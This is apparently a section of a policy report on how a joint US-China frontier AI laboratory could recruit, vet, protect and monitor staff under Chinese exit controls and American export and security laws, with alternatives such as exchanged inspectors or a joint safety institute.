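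## What shared staffing with an autocracy would demand

Before anyone in California could vet the engineer, China would have to let her leave, and in 2026 it was making this harder for AI researchers. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* (吳, 2026) recounts a May report by Bloomberg that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state companies. In September, Bloomberg's sources said some AI and chip executives had learned that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for a short holiday. The limits are not a blanket ban, and it is unclear how many families they affect, but the sources expected the list of people covered to grow.

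A founding treaty would therefore have to reassure Washington about spies and Beijing about losing its researchers. Existing proposals offer little help. Goldstein and Salib propose attracting the best researchers from both countries with the highest pay and the most impressive colleagues, but they set no terms for vetting them. Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on staff.

### What China fears

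China's government worries that its researchers will settle abroad, that foreign intelligence services will recruit them and that its technology will leave with them. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) links China's travel limits to fears that Western companies are poaching senior engineers. In April China blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up based in Singapore with Chinese roots. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), the travel limits may partly defeat their purpose, because ambitious researchers may now leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop.

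Under border rules that took effect on 15 September, China can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports. If they commit a crime abroad that endangers national security, China can keep them in the country for six months to three years after they return. China's internet regulator said ordinary travellers had nothing to fear, but Japan's Kyodo news agency reported that the rules were aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, according to RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง* (2026).

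Two older laws add to the risk. The State Secrets Law, which China revised in 2024, covers some science and technology. People who handle such secrets need approval to travel, and face limits on travel and new jobs for a period after they leave their posts. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, extends the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents and data related to national security and interests. It also lets the security authorities stop a citizen from leaving China if they think she might endanger national security once abroad. An engineer who explained a DeepSeek training method to an American colleague as part of her job under the treaty could be committing a crime under Chinese law, and might not find out until she next returned to China.

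China's technology export rules could also obstruct a joint laboratory. They require a licence to transfer restricted technologies abroad, whether through trade, investment or technical cooperation. Since 2020 the restricted list has included some recommendation algorithms and speech technologies. For the laboratory, these rules would be a Chinese counterpart to the American deemed export rule. Unless each government gave the laboratory a general licence, its engineers might need permission from both governments to discuss restricted technology with each other.

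China also has historical reasons to expect the United States to keep the several hundred top engineers it would send. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites two American laws that helped people with sensitive knowledge settle in the United States. A 1949 law allowed in up to a hundred defectors a year and their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

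### Terms for a founding treaty

The United States and China have not negotiated over any of these terms, so the last two columns are estimates.

| Term | Nearest precedent | Would the United States accept it? | Would China accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition for jobs, without secondment | The UN Charter, and ITER in part | Yes | Only if it could still stop some people from leaving |
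| A joint vetting board with access to home-state records | None between rivals | Reluctantly, for records on Americans | Written answers perhaps, but not its files |
| No government gives staff secret tasks or punishes them | The UN Charter and the ITER treaty | Yes, with exceptions for catching spies | It would probably sign, but might not comply |
| Close relatives can move too | Visas for the families of UN staff | Yes | For a few people at most |
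| Immunity for official work only, and expulsion for spying | The United Nations | Yes | Probably |
| Equal monitoring of American staff | None for personal monitoring | With difficulty | Yes |
| A paid wait before some later jobs | Chinese secrecy rules, and US limits on former intelligence staff | Yes, if it overrode California law | Yes |

### Hiring and home-state records

Open competition is meant to stop a government from filling the laboratory with people it has picked. China's travel approvals could defeat this, because anyone could apply but only people China approved could come. The treaty could require China to answer within 30 days whenever the laboratory chose a Chinese candidate, and count each refusal against China's annual limit on vetoes. Each engineer China kept at home would then leave it with one fewer veto to use against Americans it suspected.

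If China insisted on nominating people, the laboratory could demand five candidates for each job. Choosing among them would get it better scientists but little protection against spies, since China would have picked all five. The laboratory could also recruit from the one-third of leading Chinese-trained researchers who already work outside China and don't need permission to leave.

A joint board would be poor at judging loyalty, because its members couldn't share their best intelligence, but it could still establish facts. The Chinese state keeps personnel files on many of its citizens, as well as records of residence, military service and travel. It is unlikely to open these to American officials, but it might sign answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether an engineer has served in the army or the security services, who paid for her doctorate, and whether she has a duty to report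 to anyone.

China could lie in its signed answer about an engineer. If the board later found a photograph of her in uniform, it would know the answer was false, and China could lose one of its posts under the treaty as a penalty. Without a signed answer, the board could only accuse the engineer of leaving something off a form.

The United States would have to answer the same questions about Americans, and it has good reason to be careful about sharing their records. In 2015 it discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people, a theft that American officials blamed on China. A file on an engineer's debts and affairs can help someone recruit him as a spy as easily as it can help a vetting officer assess him. The board should therefore receive answers rather than files. Investigators from a third country could examine any documents that the two governments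 were willing to show.

### Secret tasks, punishment and relatives

The UN Charter and the ITER treaty already forbid governments from giving orders to those organizations' staff. In a treaty for a joint laboratory, China would also have to promise not to punish an engineer who refused such an order. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to assist intelligence work, so China would have to exempt the laboratory's staff by law. Otherwise, a Chinese intelligence officer could break the laboratory's treaty while following Chinese law.

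The laboratory would rarely notice a secret request from an employee's home government, which could be made in a brief conversation in Chengdu. Punishment for refusing is easier to see, such as when a consulate won't renew a passport or a brother loses his job at a state company. Staff could list their close relatives when they joined, and the laboratory could ask about them every year. Staff would also report any approach from officials, and the treaty would guarantee their salaries if they had to move to less sensitive work. Without that guarantee, an engineer who reported a threat might lose her job.

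As an invented example, suppose that Chinese officials threaten five staff members and that each has a 30 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the laboratory has an 83 percent chance of receiving at least one report. It could detect a campaign even if most victims kept quiet, but it would probably miss a single case. The chance of detection would be lower if news of one family's punishment silenced everyone else.

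China would want a matching promise that American intelligence agencies would not recruit its staff. The Peace Corps, the American volunteer programme, sets a partial precedent by refusing anyone who has worked for the CIA, so that other countries will trust its volunteers. But the United States adopted that rule for its own citizens, whereas this promise would mean giving up a rare chance to recruit people who know China's AI programme. The FBI would also still insist on being able to approach a suspected spy, and China would have no way to tell whether an agent was investigating an engineer or recruiting her.

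Moving the engineer's relatives to California would protect against threats better than any background check. The United States already offers visas to the spouses and children of people who work for international organisations. But her parents may not want to leave Chengdu, and even if they move, she will probably still have cousins and old friends there.

China currently restricts relatives' travel, and outside observers whom 吳 cites suspect that this is partly to stop whole families from fleeing. Beijing sees relatives at home as a reason for an engineer to come back, while Washington sees them as people China can threaten. No wording would fully satisfy both governments, but they could limit the number of families involved. If the laboratory had 200 Chinese staff, each with six close relatives, China would have to let 1,200 relatives leave. If only relatives of the 20 staff who could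 change or copy model weights had the right to move, the number would be 120.

A weaker version might be easier to agree on. Relatives would stay in China but have the right to visit California every year. They could still be pressured, but an unexplained refusal to let them travel would at least be a visible breach.

### Immunity and expulsion

The engineer would need immunity from both American and Chinese prosecution for explaining controlled technology at work. UN staff have immunity for official acts, but the Secretary-General must waive it when it would obstruct justice and waiving it wouldn't harm the organisation. Spying isn't an official act, so immunity didn't protect the two Soviet UN employees whom the FBI caught in 1978. A federal court in New Jersey convicted them and sentenced each to 50 years in prison.

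Neither served close to that long, because the United States exchanged them for five Soviet dissidents in 1979. A week after the FBI arrested Gennady Zakharov in 1986, the Soviet Union arrested an American journalist, Nicholas Daniloff, and both men were home within weeks. A joint laboratory's American staff would be obvious targets for hostage-taking if they travelled to China.

Expulsion would therefore usually be a better remedy than prison. The director would cut off the suspect's access at once, the accusing government would have a few days to justify its accusation to a small panel, and the suspect would leave the country if the panel agreed. The laboratory would advertise the job again. Both governments treat diplomats in much the same way, so they would probably accept this for most offences and reserve prosecution for something like the theft of a whole model. An engineer who lost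 her job on secret evidence should also get compensation and a hearing before an international tribunal, because some of those expelled would be innocent.

A Chinese engineer facing expulsion might seek asylum. China would probably ask the United States to promise to return every Chinese engineer, but the United States couldn't agree, because it has a treaty obligation not to send refugees back to persecution. A more realistic treaty would preserve the right to asylum and limit what a defector could do afterward.

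### Later jobs and equal monitoring

China's main commercial fear is that its engineers will move from the joint laboratory to Google or Anthropic. The treaty could make them wait two years on full pay before joining an American competitor, and make Americans wait before joining a Chinese one. Engineers from either country could start work back home immediately, since both governments would already have the joint laboratory's methods. Everyone would have to wait before working for a third country such as Russia.

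Both countries already have rules of this kind. Chinese employers can impose paid non-compete agreements for up to two years, and American law bars some former intelligence employees from ever working for the Chinese government. Paying people can also help, alongside restrictions. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs.

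A two-year delay would only partly protect training methods. If methods keep improving at their recent rate, a laboratory relying on the engineer's two-year-old methods would need about eight times as much computing power as one using the latest methods. That is a serious handicap, but the laboratory would still gain her judgement about which experiments are worth trying.

Equal monitoring would require Americans to report foreign contacts, travel and large changes in their finances too. The security case for this is strong because many Americans with security clearances have spied, and China would reject a system that monitored only its citizens. American staff would reasonably worry about who read their reports, so the monitoring office would need to employ people from third countries. The office could tell the director that an American had failed to explain a large payment, but not send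 the employee's bank statements to Beijing.

### American laws in the way

| Law or rule | Problem for the laboratory | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|
| Deemed export rule | A licence for each Chinese employee | A general licence from the Commerce Department |
| Arms export regulations and a 1990 sanctions law | Refusal of licences for China | A presidential finding that an exception serves the national interest, and new regulations |
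| Executive Order 12968 | Clearances only for citizens, with narrow exceptions | A new order, or a separate system of secrecy for the laboratory |
| Atomic Energy Act | Strict limits on nuclear weapons data | Keeping the data out of the laboratory |
| Section 6222 | No Chinese citizens in non-public areas of nuclear weapons sites | Building the laboratory elsewhere |
| Wolf Amendment | No bilateral work with China by NASA or the White House science office without special permission | Permission from Congress, or another agency in charge |
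| California employment law | Most non-compete agreements are void | An express override in federal law |

The ban at the weapons laboratories covers "agents" of the four countries as well as their citizens, according to the U.S. Code. It might therefore apply to a Dutch physicist sent by a Chinese ministry. A waiver wouldn't allow classified AI work, since waivers don't extend to classified data.

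The president could change some of these rules alone, and a 1945 law already allows him to grant immunities to international organisations that the United States has joined. But a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, where several members want to keep Chinese citizens out of all the national laboratories. Congress could also override the treaty inside the United States with a later law. Each side would know that the other's commitments might not last, since the next Congress could remove the Chinese engineers' legal protection and Beijing could ignore its own promises.

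### Two Chinese applicants

Suppose the engineer now works at DeepSeek and applies for a job training the joint laboratory's newest model. A colleague from a university in Beijing applies to study safety methods on models that anyone can download, and will publish everything she finds.

| Stage | Engineer who handles weights | Colleague who publishes safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to leave | Required, with an answer in 30 days | Required only if she moves to California |
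| Records | Signed answers from China, and checks in other countries | Identity, degrees and employer |
| Veto by the United States | Possible | None, apart from the usual visa rules |
| Relatives | Close family may move | Ordinary visas |
| Access | Older models for a year, then the newest with a partner | Public models |
| Monitoring | Computer logs, finances and foreign contacts | Ordinary computer security |
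| After she leaves | Two years' paid wait before joining an American company | No restriction |

China might well refuse to send the engineer, who could be on its list of restricted staff. Suppose it agrees and certifies that she has never worked for the army or the security services. American intelligence has no record of her. It has a few vetoes left this year and could use one to be safe, but doesn't. Her husband and daughter come with her, and her parents stay in Chengdu.

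For the first year she works on older models while the laboratory learns how she behaves. Then she moves to the newest one. An American must approve her changes to the training code, and she can't unlock the stored weights unless both owners agree.

In her third year, two officials visit her father and ask about his taxes. She thinks this is a threat and reports it. The laboratory moves her to work on public models at full pay and complains to Beijing, which replies that the tax inquiry is genuine. Nobody in California can tell whether this is true. The laboratory loses her main work for a while, and there may have been no threat, but she has not had to choose between her father and her colleagues.

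If she had given in and told no one, she could have described the training methods to the officials, who were entitled to them anyway. To do worse damage, she would have had to get a harmful change past her American partner or find a way to copy the weights while the model was running. Divided access would have protected the laboratory more than any information in her file, though it would not have protected whatever she had learned about Google from friends in California.

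Officials might visit the safety researcher's father too, but she would have no laboratory secrets to give them. She would cost little to vet and could do much of her work from Beijing. But if she needed to test her methods on the newest model with its safeguards off, she would need the same checks as the engineer.

### Separate laboratories with exchanged inspectors

The two countries could avoid most of these terms by keeping separate laboratories and sending each other inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket plant in Utah, and Americans lived beside one at Votkinsk in Russia. They could examine large vehicles leaving the plants but could not move freely inside the plants.

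AI inspectors would need to see more. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban the largest training runs. Medium-sized runs would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, who could not take away data or storage devices. Each country would also face at most 20 surprise inspections a year at other sites, by people whom both it and the country requesting the inspection had approved.

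The draft contains few provisions on who would work for its international technical body. The United States and China would jointly appoint a Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall that person. Each member country would send a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict. The draft has no clause on how to recruit or vet the rest of the staff, how to balance their nationalities or what immunity they should have. It leaves many details to later annexes, but this is a large gap because the staff would have supervised access to the code and data for every training run above a modest size.

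The technical body would also have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both governments. This reduces the need for spies inside the body, much as shared results would in a joint laboratory, but an American company could then be giving its training methods to China through the inspection system. The treaty would make those methods less valuable by banning frontier training. The same access would do much more harm if the two countries kept racing and merely exchanged inspectors.

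The draft's protection for researchers is uneven. Countries would have to offer asylum to people who reported violations and to their families, and punishing an informant would break the treaty. But American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers, and the home state could supervise. A Chinese researcher is unlikely to describe a secret project with a Chinese official in the room. China would also have to let informants' families leave, but it has just begun to restrict such travel.

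Inspectors still have practical advantages over shared staff. There would be fewer of them, they could stay for weeks instead of years, and either side could reject one without losing an irreplaceable researcher. The American ban at the weapons laboratories already exempts nuclear inspectors, though AI inspectors would probably need a separate exemption.

### Joint work on safety alone

A joint safety institute would demand even less. Its staff could work on public models and publish their results, so most of them would need only the checks that the safety researcher had. A still less demanding option would be to begin with some of the early steps that Scher and colleagues suggest. Governments could agree how to test whether public models help people make biological weapons, warn each other before large training runs, and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems,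 leaving out weights and algorithms. A few officials could do much of this without a shared laboratory.

Goldstein and Salib want a joint laboratory to give both countries the same frontier model. Neither inspectors nor a safety institute would do that, so each government could still fear that the other was ahead. Inspectors might reduce that fear by enforcing limits on training, but an institute that studied public models could not. Governments that mainly want safer AI have little reason to accept the much harder terms of shared frontier staffing. Governments that want to end the race would need either those terms or strict limits on what everyone can build.

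The governments could also start with the institute and decide about a laboratory later. After five years, the institute's Chinese and American researchers would have a record of work and conduct written by neither home state. If the governments then wanted people to handle shared model weights, they could look first among researchers who had worked together there.
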